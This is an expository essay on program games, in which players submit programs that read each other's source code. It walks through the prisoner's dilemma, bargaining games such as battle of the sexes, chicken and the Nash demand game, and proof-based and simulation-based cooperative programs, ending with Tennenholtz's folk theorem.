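# Choosing among several efficient outcomes when programs can read each other's source code

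## Games played by programs that can read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action for the player who submitted it. Economists and computer scientists have studied this setting since the 1980s, chiefly because self-interested players who would betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma if they acted directly can submit programs that cooperate.

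The programs can represent any commitment whose content depends on someone else's. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of countries whose climate bills bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have in mind AI systems whose source code other AI systems can inspect.

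Nearly everyone who writes a program for the prisoner's dilemma hopes for the same result, which makes it an easy case in one respect. Many other games have several good results, and the players disagree about which is best. Two designers who work separately may then write programs that aim for different results, and it is far from obvious that reading each other's code will help the programs settle on one.

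### The prisoner's dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) keeps the structure but replaces the prisoners with two computer users, who each decide whether to open some of their private disk space to the public. Both users do better if both open their disks than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own disk closed while the other's is open. Opening the disk is called "cooperating" and keeping it closed is called "defecting".

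Game theorists write such a situation as a payoff matrix: a table with a row for each action of the first player, a column for each action of the second, and two numbers in every cell. The first number is the payoff of the player who chooses the row (call this player Row) and the second is the payoff of the player who chooses the column (Column). With suitable numbers the prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

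| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers cover everything the player cares about. If Row felt bad about exploiting Column, the 5 would already be lower.

An action is a best response to what the other player does if no other action earns more against it. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defection is therefore Row's best response either way, and Column's too, since the game is symmetric. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing action alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, because a player who cooperates can always earn more by switching to defection.

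*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) lists three arguments for defecting, all of which hold for these payoffs. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 2, while cooperation may bring 0. Finally, defection earns more whatever the other player does, which Howard considers the most powerful argument.

Yet both players would prefer the 3 they get from mutual cooperation to the 2 they get from mutual defection. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Mutual defection is inefficient because mutual cooperation is better for both players. Mutual cooperation is efficient. The two outcomes with a lone defector are also efficient, even though they are unfair, because any change from (5, 0) would leave the player with 5 worse off.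 These unequal outcomes cause little trouble in the prisoner's dilemma, because the player who gets 0 could have had at least 2 by defecting and has no reason to accept less. Excluding them leaves mutual cooperation as the only efficient outcome among the four in the table.

A promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs, and a player can earn 5 by breaking a promise the other believes. Each player would like to make their own cooperation depend on the other's. In a repeated game they can do this by punishing a betrayal in a later round, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium*, but a single game has no later round. The rule "I cooperate exactly if you do" is also ambiguous, because if both players adopt it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. Programs let players state a conditional commitment that determines which of the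 two happens.

### From actions to programs

Start with an ordinary game such as the one above, and call it the base game. The program game built on it has the same two players, now in the role of designers, and runs in this order:

1. Both designers learn the base game and its payoffs.
2. Each designer writes a program without seeing the other's, and submits it. From now on neither can change a line.
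3. Each program receives the text of the other program and runs.
4. Each program outputs one action of the base game. The two actions take effect together, and the designers receive the payoffs in the corresponding cell.

The designers write their programs in step 2, and the programs read each other in step 3, so a designer cannot revise a program after seeing an opponent's. A program can treat different opponents differently only if its designer wrote that in beforehand, for opponents the designer had never seen.

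In the basic program game, each designer submits a program once, and a designer who guessed wrong about the other program finds out from the payoff. Some experiments allow repeated submissions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models acted as designers over ten rounds, and before each new round a model could inspect the code its opponent had submitted in the previous one. This lets designers learn from a clash and try again.

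A little notation makes the definition exact. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two programs, and p₁(p₂) for the action that p₁ outputs when it reads p₂. The programs together produce the pair of actions (p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). If u₁ is the first player's payoff in the base game, then that player's payoff in the program game is

U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

and likewise for the second player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither designer gains by submitting a different one. For the first designer this means that U₁(p₁′, p₂) is no greater than U₁(p₁, p₂) for any alternative program p₁′, and the second designer's condition is the mirror image. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

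The formula also shows where the new possibilities come from. In the base game, a player who considers switching from cooperation to defection holds the other player's action fixed. In the program game, a designer who considers switching from p₁ to p₁′ holds the other player's *program* fixed, but that program will read p₁′ instead of p₁, so the other player's action may change too. Defecting still earns more than cooperating against any given action, but the designer can't assume that the other player's action will stay the same.

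### A program that cooperates with its copies

The oldest and simplest program that uses the other program's source code cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. It has been called MIRROR and CliqueBot, among other names.

Suppose both designers submit the copy-comparing program. Each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each designer gets 3. If one designer submits any other program instead, the texts differ and the copy-comparing program defects. The most anyone can get against a defector is 2, so neither designer gains by deviating, and the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation.

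It helps to see this next to the two simplest programs of all, which ignore their input and always play the same action:

| | Copy-comparing | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-comparing** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Among these three programs, the copy-comparing one never does worse than "always defect", and it does better when it plays a copy of itself. This does not hold against all programs, since someone could write an odd one that cooperates only with "always defect". Howard illustrates the advantage with an imaginary tournament of ten programs, five that always defect and five that compare copies, in which each program plays every other once. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the defectors finish with 9 points each and the copy-comparers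 with 13.

The bottom right corner of the table is a second equilibrium. If the other designer has submitted "always defect", no program can earn more than 2, so two such programs are also in equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that whenever a pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium. Mutual transparency therefore adds equilibria without removing these. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, then, a designer has to choose between equilibria, although the choice between 3 each and 2 each is easy.

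A program can recognise a copy of itself, even though it cannot store its complete text along with instructions for comparing it, since it would then have to be longer than itself. Howard's program instead has two parts, the second of which is the first in quotation marks. It checks that the opponent's first part matches the quotation, and then that the rest is the same quotation again. This takes 37 lines of BASIC. Most later authors simply assume that every program has access to its own text. Oesterheld (2022) explains in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this assumption makes no difference to the results.

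A more serious weakness is that the test is so strict. Howard already noted that adding a few blank spaces to one copy stops the two programs from matching. They then defect against each other, though they behave identically towards everyone else. Cooper and colleagues imagine a designer from a different community who writes a slightly different version in good faith, with the same result. The natural fix would be to compare behaviour instead of text, but van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. Later authors have built more tolerant programs, which cooperate after proving something about the opponent or after simulating it. In the blank-space case, the designers differed only in how they wrote their programs. Both wanted 3 each, and either would gladly have used the other's text had they known it.

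R. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program, and its use in the prisoner's dilemma, in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard reached the same result independently in an article published in 1988, and learned of McAfee's paper only just before publication. Howard had started from Ken Binmore's suggestion to study players who carry a coded description of themselves on their foreheads. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the setting in a 1998 book. In 2004, Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard definition and the name "program equilibrium", and showed that the same device can support a vast range of outcomes in other games, which contributes to the problem of choosing among them.

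### What the setting takes for granted

The basic model makes four strong assumptions. One is that both designers know the whole payoff matrix, including the other player's payoffs. If their programs fail to reach a good outcome, the reason cannot be that one designer misjudged what the other wanted. The designers are still uncertain about each other's programs, and that is enough to cause such failures.

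Programs can also read all of each other's code, and the code they read is the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since in practice an outsider may be able to query an AI model without seeing its inner workings. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium the more they could learn about each other. Full readability is thus the most favourable case, and a difficulty that remains in this case is unlikely to go away when programs see less.

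The programs must halt. If two programs each run the other and copy its action, they will run forever, and the payoff matrix gives no payoffs for that case. Howard imposes a time limit, Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, and Oesterheld suggests treating a program that never halts as if it had defected. The choice of method matters little here, as long as every pair of programs produces a pair of actions.

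The designers submit their programs simultaneously and independently, so neither can read the other's program before submitting. If one could publish a program first, the other would read it and write a best response. The first designer would anticipate that response when choosing a program, and could gain a great deal by going first.

This last assumption fits poorly with the idea of equilibrium. A program equilibrium is a property of a pair of programs, but each designer chooses only one and has to guess the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues observe that research on program games has concentrated on which equilibria exist and has paid less attention to how designers might fail to arrive at the same one. That neglect is excusable for the prisoner's dilemma, because a designer can be fairly confident about which outcome the other designer is hoping for. Designers lack that confidence in games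 such as battle of the sexes, chicken or the Nash demand game, which have several efficient outcomes that the players rank differently. Each designer has to decide which of these outcomes to aim for, when the other may just as reasonably have settled on a different one.

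## Which outcome counts as cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two actions is called "cooperate", so a program's designer already knows what cooperation means. In other games, no action has that label, so the designer needs a way to tell which outcome the other designer would also regard as cooperative.

A cooperative outcome should be efficient and should give both players more than they would get without cooperating, since a player with nothing to gain has no reason to take part. If only one outcome meets both requirements, two designers who have never spoken can each find it and expect the other to find it too. If several do, the designers need a further reason to choose one, and the same reason has to occur to both.

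### The prisoner's dilemma, once and four times

In a single prisoner's dilemma, only (3, 3) meets both requirements, since the other two efficient outcomes leave one player worse off than mutual defection. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) write in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that such games have a "single salient notion" of cooperation, and that this makes it relatively easy for separate developers to end up with compatible systems.

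The uniqueness is fragile, though. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, lets two players who know each other's source code play the same prisoner's dilemma for four rounds and adds up the payoffs:

| Over four rounds | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| Only the second player ever defects, and does so once | 9 | 14 |
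| Both always defect | 8 | 8 |

The 9 comes from three rounds at 3 and one at 0, and the 14 from three rounds at 3 and one at 5. Both players get more than 8. The outcome is also efficient: its payoffs add up to 23, and the only way to reach a higher total is to cooperate throughout, which would cost the second player 2. The mirror image, (14, 9), is just as good by these standards. So three outcomes now qualify, and the players rank them differently. (Yudkowsky's own question is which of these deals a player should refuse.)

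A single round has the same problem if the two programs can observe a shared random signal. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second uses the signal to defect with probability one quarter. The expected payoffs are 2.25 and 3.5, which are the four-round totals divided by four. Any probability of defection below one third gives both players an expected payoff above 2. A designer who arrives at (3, 3) by elimination has therefore implicitly ruled out uneven mixtures.

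Most people come back to (12, 12) because the game is symmetric. The two players have the same actions and payoffs, so any argument for (9, 14) is an equally good argument for (14, 9). Mutual cooperation is the only efficient outcome that treats the players alike. In an earlier draft on the same subject, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021) compare four standard rules for choosing among efficient outcomes, and all four select mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

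Demski (2020) argues in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, and that a repeated one has many efficient equilibria that favour different players. Two players who each insist on a different equilibrium may end up defecting against each other forever. In Demski's example, each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates only two thirds of the time, Alice averages 2⅓ and Bob 1⅓. Bob still prefers this to mutual defection, so Alice may hold out for it.

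Stastny and colleagues treat the repeated game as easy because symmetry singles out one of its many equilibria. Demski does not dispute the mathematics and grants that equal cooperation is the obvious fair outcome in the textbook game, but doubts that real games are symmetric enough to have such an outcome. How far designers can rely on a natural cooperative outcome therefore depends on how well symmetry singles one out, and it does this much less well in other games.

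### Battle of the sexes

Two people want to go to a concert together. Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky, and neither enjoys either concert alone. Game theorists know this game as battle of the sexes, or as Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Column goes to Bach | Column goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the main issue is whether the players will cooperate. In the game considered here, they agree that cooperating is better but disagree about the best outcome (Osborne 2004, *Nash Equilibrium*). Osborne's example is two merging firms with different computer technologies. Both will be better off if they use the same technology, but each prefers its own.

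Meeting at Bach gives Row 2 and Column 1. It is a Nash equilibrium because either player would get 0 by switching concerts alone. Meeting at Stravinsky is an equilibrium for the same reason. Going to different concerts is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by joining the other.

There is one more equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Row has no reason to randomise unless both concerts promise the same payoff. If Column goes to Bach with probability q, Row expects 2q from Bach and 1 − q from Stravinsky, and the two are equal when q = 1/3. The same calculation for Column shows that Row must go to Bach with probability 2/3. Each player therefore goes to their own favourite two times out of three. They meet with probability

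(2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9,

and they are just as likely to sit alone, each at their own favourite. In the remaining ninth of cases each has gone to the other's favourite, and they miss each other out of politeness. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, note that each player expects only 2/3, less than the 1 they would get by always giving way to the other.

Both (2, 1) and (1, 2) are efficient, and both give each player more than the 0 they get from spending the evening apart or the 2/3 they get on average in the random equilibrium. Cooperation clearly means meeting, but the payoffs in the table don't determine where.

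Symmetry doesn't select one of the efficient outcomes either. Osborne and Rubinstein rewrite the game so that each player chooses between "my favourite" and "the other's favourite". This makes the game symmetric, because both players have the same actions and payoffs. Yet they meet only if one chooses "my favourite" and the other chooses "the other's favourite", so both efficient outcomes treat them unequally. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, both choose at random, and each gets less on average than in either efficient outcome. A coin flip that both programs can observe would give each player 1.5 on average, if both designers had thought of using one.

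People often choose among such outcomes by convention. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading one equilibrium as a norm that the younger player yields to the older. Two designers can use this kind of norm only if both know it and both know who is older. Choosing cautiously is no substitute for a norm. Another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples raises both players' payoffs to 0.5 when each is alone at their own favourite, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A player who chooses the action with the best worst case then always goes to their own favourite, so two players who reason this way never meet.

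Battle of the sexes is a simple example of a bargaining problem, which is a game with several efficient outcomes that the players rank differently. Both players must also prefer each of these outcomes to a failure to cooperate. Without this restriction, the single prisoner's dilemma would qualify because of (5, 0) and (0, 5), which the exploited player would never accept.

Stastny and colleagues also require the outcome to be an equilibrium of the base game. This is too strict for program games, because programs can secure outcomes that are not equilibria of the base game, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Once these outcomes count, the four-round prisoner's dilemma is also a bargaining problem, though one with an obvious even outcome.

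### The Nash demand game

Battle of the sexes has only two candidates, and a designer who guesses at random will be right half the time. Other bargaining problems have far more. In the Nash demand game, which goes back to *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), two players have a sum of money to divide, say 100 dollars. Each names a demand, a whole number from 0 to 100, without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing. (This is the rule in an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein, who use ten identical objects instead of dollars.)

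Any pair of demands that add up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing their demand alone. If the demands are 70 and 30, for example, the player who demands 70 would get nothing by asking for more, and would get less by asking for less. The same holds for the player who demands 30. If the demands are 100 and 0, the player who demands 0 gets nothing, but would also get nothing with any other demand.

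That makes 101 equilibria, all efficient. In all but the two where one player takes everything, both players get more than they would if they failed to agree. The players rank these 99 in opposite orders, because a larger share for Row leaves less for Column.

In one further equilibrium, both players demand 100 and get nothing, so two players can each respond as well as possible to the other and still fail to cooperate. Neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because a demand of 0 brings 0 and any higher demand takes the total above 100. No other wasteful pair of demands is an equilibrium. If the demands add up to less than 100, either player can gain by asking for more. If they add up to more than 100 and one player demands less than 100, the other can gain by lowering their demand to what remains.

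An even split is an obvious choice. It is efficient, symmetric and an equilibrium, and no outcome in the battle of the sexes table is all three. A designer who demands 50 can reasonably hope that the other program will demand 50 too. But uneven splits can also be equilibria. A designer who expects the other program to demand 70 does best to demand 30, and vice versa. If both designers expect a demand of 30 and therefore demand 70, they get nothing.

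### Chicken

In chicken each player can insist or yield. Two drivers who approach a narrow bridge from opposite sides are in this position: each would like to cross first, but if neither stops they crash. The payoffs might be:

| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player whose opponent yields does best by insisting, which gets 4 instead of 3, and a player whose opponent insists does best by yielding, which gets 1 instead of 0. The two outcomes in which exactly one player insists are therefore equilibria. Mutual yielding is not, because either player could get 4 by insisting instead. In a third equilibrium, each player randomly insists half the time, so they both insist and crash one time in four, and each gets 2 on average.

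Mutual yielding is still efficient, because every other outcome in the table leaves at least one player with less than 3. A coin flip between (4, 1) and (1, 4) would give each player an average of 2.5. Because mutual yielding is both efficient and symmetric, one could object that chicken has a natural cooperative outcome after all, as the prisoner's dilemma does. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, groups the two games together as social dilemmas, situations in which individual incentives discourage cooperation that could be better for everyone.

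With these payoffs the objection is largely right. Programs can sustain mutual yielding even though it is not an equilibrium of the base game. A copy-comparing program yields to its copies and insists against every other program, so a designer facing it gets 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two copies are therefore a program equilibrium, just as in the prisoner's dilemma.

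The unequal outcomes are harder to dismiss in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploited player would do better by defecting too, whereas in chicken, a player who yields to an insister gets 1 and would get 0 by insisting as well. A designer who submits a program that always insists can therefore reasonably hope that the other program will yield, though it may not.

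The objection also depends on the exact numbers. Lower the payoff from mutual yielding to 2 and raise the payoff from insisting alone to 5:

| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 5 |
| **Row insists** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player still likes insisting alone best, then mutual yielding, then yielding alone, then a crash. But a coin flip between (5, 1) and (1, 5) now gives each player 3 on average, which is more than either gets from mutual yielding. Mutual yielding is therefore efficient only if the programs can't randomise together. If they can, the better symmetric choice is to let a coin flip decide who insists, so a designer whose program yields to everyone is aiming for the wrong outcome.

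The coin flip beats mutual yielding whenever the payoffs of the player who insists and the player who yields add up to more than twice the payoff from mutual yielding. An exercise in Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* has a matrix with the structure of chicken, with payoffs of 3 for mutual yielding and 5 and 1 when one player insists, so the coin flip does exactly as well as mutual yielding. In an exercise on the same game in Osborne's *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004), where it is called Hawk–Dove, the payoffs work out to 3 for mutual yielding and 6 and 1 when one player insists, so the coin flip gives each player half a point more on average. "Both players yield" therefore correctly describes cooperation in only some games of chicken, even though the players rank the four outcomes the same way in all of them.

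### What asymmetric payoffs do

The arguments for mutual yielding, a fair coin flip and an even split of 100 dollars all assume that the players are in the same position, so changing one number can be enough to undermine them. Suppose that in the chicken table where mutual yielding gives each player 3, insisting alone is worth 9 to Row instead of 4, perhaps because Row is in a hurry. Column's payoffs stay the same.

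Mutual yielding still gives both players 3, but it is no longer the best they can do together. If a shared lottery lets Row insist with probability 0.3 and Column with probability 0.7, Row expects 3.4 and Column 3.1. Every lottery that gives Row a chance between one quarter and one third is better for both players than mutual yielding. Within that range, Row prefers a chance close to one third, where the expected payoffs approach 3.67 for Row and 3 for Column. Column prefers one close to one quarter, where they approach 3 for Row and 3.25 for Column. Swapping the players would now change the game, so the designers can't use symmetry to choose a point in between.

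Stastny and colleagues make the same point with a battle of the sexes in which meeting at Bach gives payoffs of (4, 1) and meeting at Stravinsky gives (2, 2). A designer who cares about the total will choose Bach, which yields 5 instead of 4, while one who cares about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 instead of 1. Both principles are impartial, because neither favours a player for being Row or Column. In the symmetric version of the game, impartial designers with a shared coin would agree to flip it. In this version, two impartial designers may follow different principles and send their players to different concerts.

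Asymmetry isn't always a problem. In another game from the same paper, the two meeting places pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). Column slightly prefers the second, but the paper argues that no impartial standard would choose it. Swapping the players turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), and both of these numbers are lower than their counterparts in (15, 10). The game still meets the definition of a bargaining problem because both outcomes are efficient, but in practice a designer who insisted on (1, 11) should expect few others to do the same.

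All of these comparisons set one player's payoffs beside the other's, which may not make sense. Osborne explains that payoffs describe how a player ranks outcomes and lotteries between them. We can choose any numbers for the best and worst outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher one, and the player's preferences then determine the rest. Doubling all of Column's payoffs therefore doesn't change what Column wants. But it turns the game with (4, 1) and (2, 2) into one with (4, 2) and (2, 4), which is the ordinary symmetric battle of the sexes with every number doubled.

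So the supposedly asymmetric game is asymmetric only for someone who thinks a point for Row is worth as much as a point for Column. A designer who thinks this has to choose between the larger total and the more equal payoffs. A designer who thinks the units are arbitrary sees a symmetric game and will want to flip a coin. Yudkowsky concedes the general point in a note to the four-round example, which assumes there is some method of finding the fair outcome.

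No choice of units makes the chicken game with the hurried driver symmetric. Row gains 6 when the outcome changes from mutual yielding to Row insisting alone, which is three times the 2 it gains when the outcome changes from Row yielding alone to mutual yielding. Column's corresponding gains are 1 and 2, so the first is half the second. Changing the units doesn't change these ratios. Designers may therefore disagree about what is fair in a given game, and sometimes about whether the game is symmetric.

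### Easier problems that look similar

A game with several equilibria is not necessarily a bargaining problem. Osborne and Rubinstein describe two people who want to meet at one of three stadium gates, yellow, blue or green, and don't care which. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. This is a pure coordination game with three efficient equilibria. Two designers who can't communicate may well choose different gates, but neither has any reason to hold out for a particular one. If the yellow gate is a well-known meeting place, both will gladly choose it.

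The draft by Stastny and colleagues shows how much this indifference is worth. Each side announces which outcomes it would accept, and a random draw picks one of the outcomes on both lists. If the lists have nothing in common, the players fail to coordinate. In a pure coordination game with two options, a player who accepts both is certain to get 1, whatever the other side announces. Being flexible costs nothing. The results are different for the battle of the sexes with (4, 1) and (2, 2), played repeatedly, where the average payoffs per round are:

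| | Column accepts only (4, 1) | Column accepts only (2, 2) | Column accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts only (4, 1)** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts only (2, 2)** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both accept either outcome, Row averages 3 and Column 1.5. But Row can get 4 by refusing (2, 2), and Column can get 2 by refusing (4, 1). If both refuse, they get nothing. A player who accepts either outcome prevents this failure but gives the other a reason to hold out for the outcome it prefers, so the players now conflict over who will be flexible.

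The stag hunt poses a different difficulty. Osborne takes it from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while each is tempted to run after a hare. With two hunters the payoffs are:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Only the first is efficient, and both players prefer it to every other outcome. A player may still hunt hare for fear that the other will. Programs that read each other's source code can remove this fear. A program that hunts stag with its copies and hare with everyone else gets 2 against a copy and at least 1 against any other program.

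In collective action problems such as the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on an outcome they would like to reach but lack a safe way to reach it. A conditional program provides one. In a bargaining problem, the same program can carry out any of several agreements, but its designer first has to choose one.

Many real situations combine the two. As Demski observes, hunters often have several stags to choose from, and different hunters prefer different ones. They catch nothing unless they all go after the same stag, so even hunters who trust each other to stay at their posts must also agree on which stag to hunt.

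## How a program aims at an outcome, and why almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

A conditional program has a target, a compliance test and a fallback. The target is the outcome the program is meant to bring about. The compliance test checks whether the other program is playing its part in that outcome, and the fallback is what the program does if the other fails the test. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy-comparing program's target is mutual cooperation. It tests compliance by comparing the two programs' source code, and it defects if they don't match.

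A designer can change any of these parts and keep the rest. In chicken, a program that aims for both players to yield can use the same test and fallback as one that aims for Row to insist alone. Researchers have focused much of their work on the test. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says that a lot of the work since the early papers has looked for equilibria that don't depend on where a designer puts spaces and semicolons.

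### Comparing texts

A program that compares texts checks the other program's target, test, fallback and punctuation all at once, so a difference of a few blank spaces is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other.

A designer could instead give the program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, find this brittle, because someone has to draw up the list in advance and make sure that every program on it would cooperate in return. A program can easily pass a looser check and still defect. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. The winner, as far as Oesterheld remembers, contained such words and defected anyway.

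### Proving that the other program complies

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Such proofs are possible because logicians can translate claims about any computer program, such as "this program cooperates with that one", into statements of arithmetic. As long as everything provable is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

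The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, implies that they cooperate.

Suppose a proof system can show, for some statement S, that if there is a proof of S, then S is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S itself. The condition sounds trivial, since we normally trust that whatever a good system proves is true. But the system can't prove this about every statement. If it could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", Löb's theorem would give it a proof that 0 = 1. In the case of two FairBots, their code supplies the missing link. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate":

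1. By its code, each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. Anyone with a proof of S also has a proof that either program cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof of S, each program has the proof it needs, both cooperate, and S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only logic and the text of the programs, so the proof system can carry them out too. It can therefore prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true.
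5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S. Both programs find the proof they are looking for and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The argument works even if the two programs have different source code. FairBots cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages, and in many cases even if they used different proof systems. The argument also extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. If "cooperates" becomes "plays its part of the target", the same five steps work for any target that two such programs share.

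It matters, however, whether a program searches for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a version of FairBot called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", with its mirror image CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Two CUPODs with a long enough search defect against each other, because the five steps apply to the statement "both programs defect". This happens even though CUPOD looks kinder because it cooperates by default.

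Both programs search only through proofs of up to k characters, since a real program can't search forever. The limit can change the outcome. If k is 10, CUPOD cooperates with "always defect", because even the simple proof that its opponent defects is longer than that, but if k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to limited searches, and with a large enough limit two copies of DUPOC cooperate, just as two FairBots do.

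Self-referential arguments like these are easy to get wrong. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a version of the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines. The Lean version also settles the question of what DUPOC and CUPOD do against each other when they have the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC gives CUPOD, and vice versa. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length. If both programs cooperated, the swap would imply that both defect, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out mutual defection, so one program cooperates and the other defects. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

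Some other pairings remain open because nobody knows how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length will fail.

Proof search can also be impractical. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program such as a large neural network. Running the program to see what it does is often much easier.

### Simulating the other program

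In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld describes a program that can simulate a copy of itself without running forever. With a small probability ε, say 5%, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the resulting move.

When two of these programs meet, Row's program usually simulates Column's, the simulated program usually simulates Row's, and so on. The chain has a 5% chance of stopping at each level, so it eventually stops, after 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates without running a simulation. The program that simulated it cooperates in response, and so does every program further up. Both real programs therefore cooperate every time, although each cooperates unconditionally only 5% of the time.

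Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program, levels of simulation take the place of rounds.

A designer gains nothing by defecting against this program. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, "always defect" gets 5 when the other program cooperates without simulating and 2 when it simulates first. With ε = 0.05, that averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15, while another copy of the simulating program would get 3. Two such programs are in equilibrium as long as ε is no more than one third.

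A program that simulates its opponent responds the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code differs. But simulation only samples behaviour, so it may miss an opponent that misbehaves occasionally.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The fallback determines what a designer loses by submitting a program that fails the compliance test. The harshest fallback holds that designer to their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

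In one version of chicken, each player gets 3 if both yield and 0 if both insist and crash. If only one insists, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If Column insists with probability q, Row expects 3 − 2q from yielding and 4 − 4q from insisting. Both payoffs fall as q rises, so Column hurts Row most by always insisting. Row's best reply is then to yield, which gives 1 instead of 0. Row's minimax payoff is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is Column's.

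Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce a pair of payoffs exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The players could obtain it in the base game by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising.
- It gives each player at least that player's minimax payoff.

Game theorists call a result of this form a folk theorem, after an older one about repeated games.

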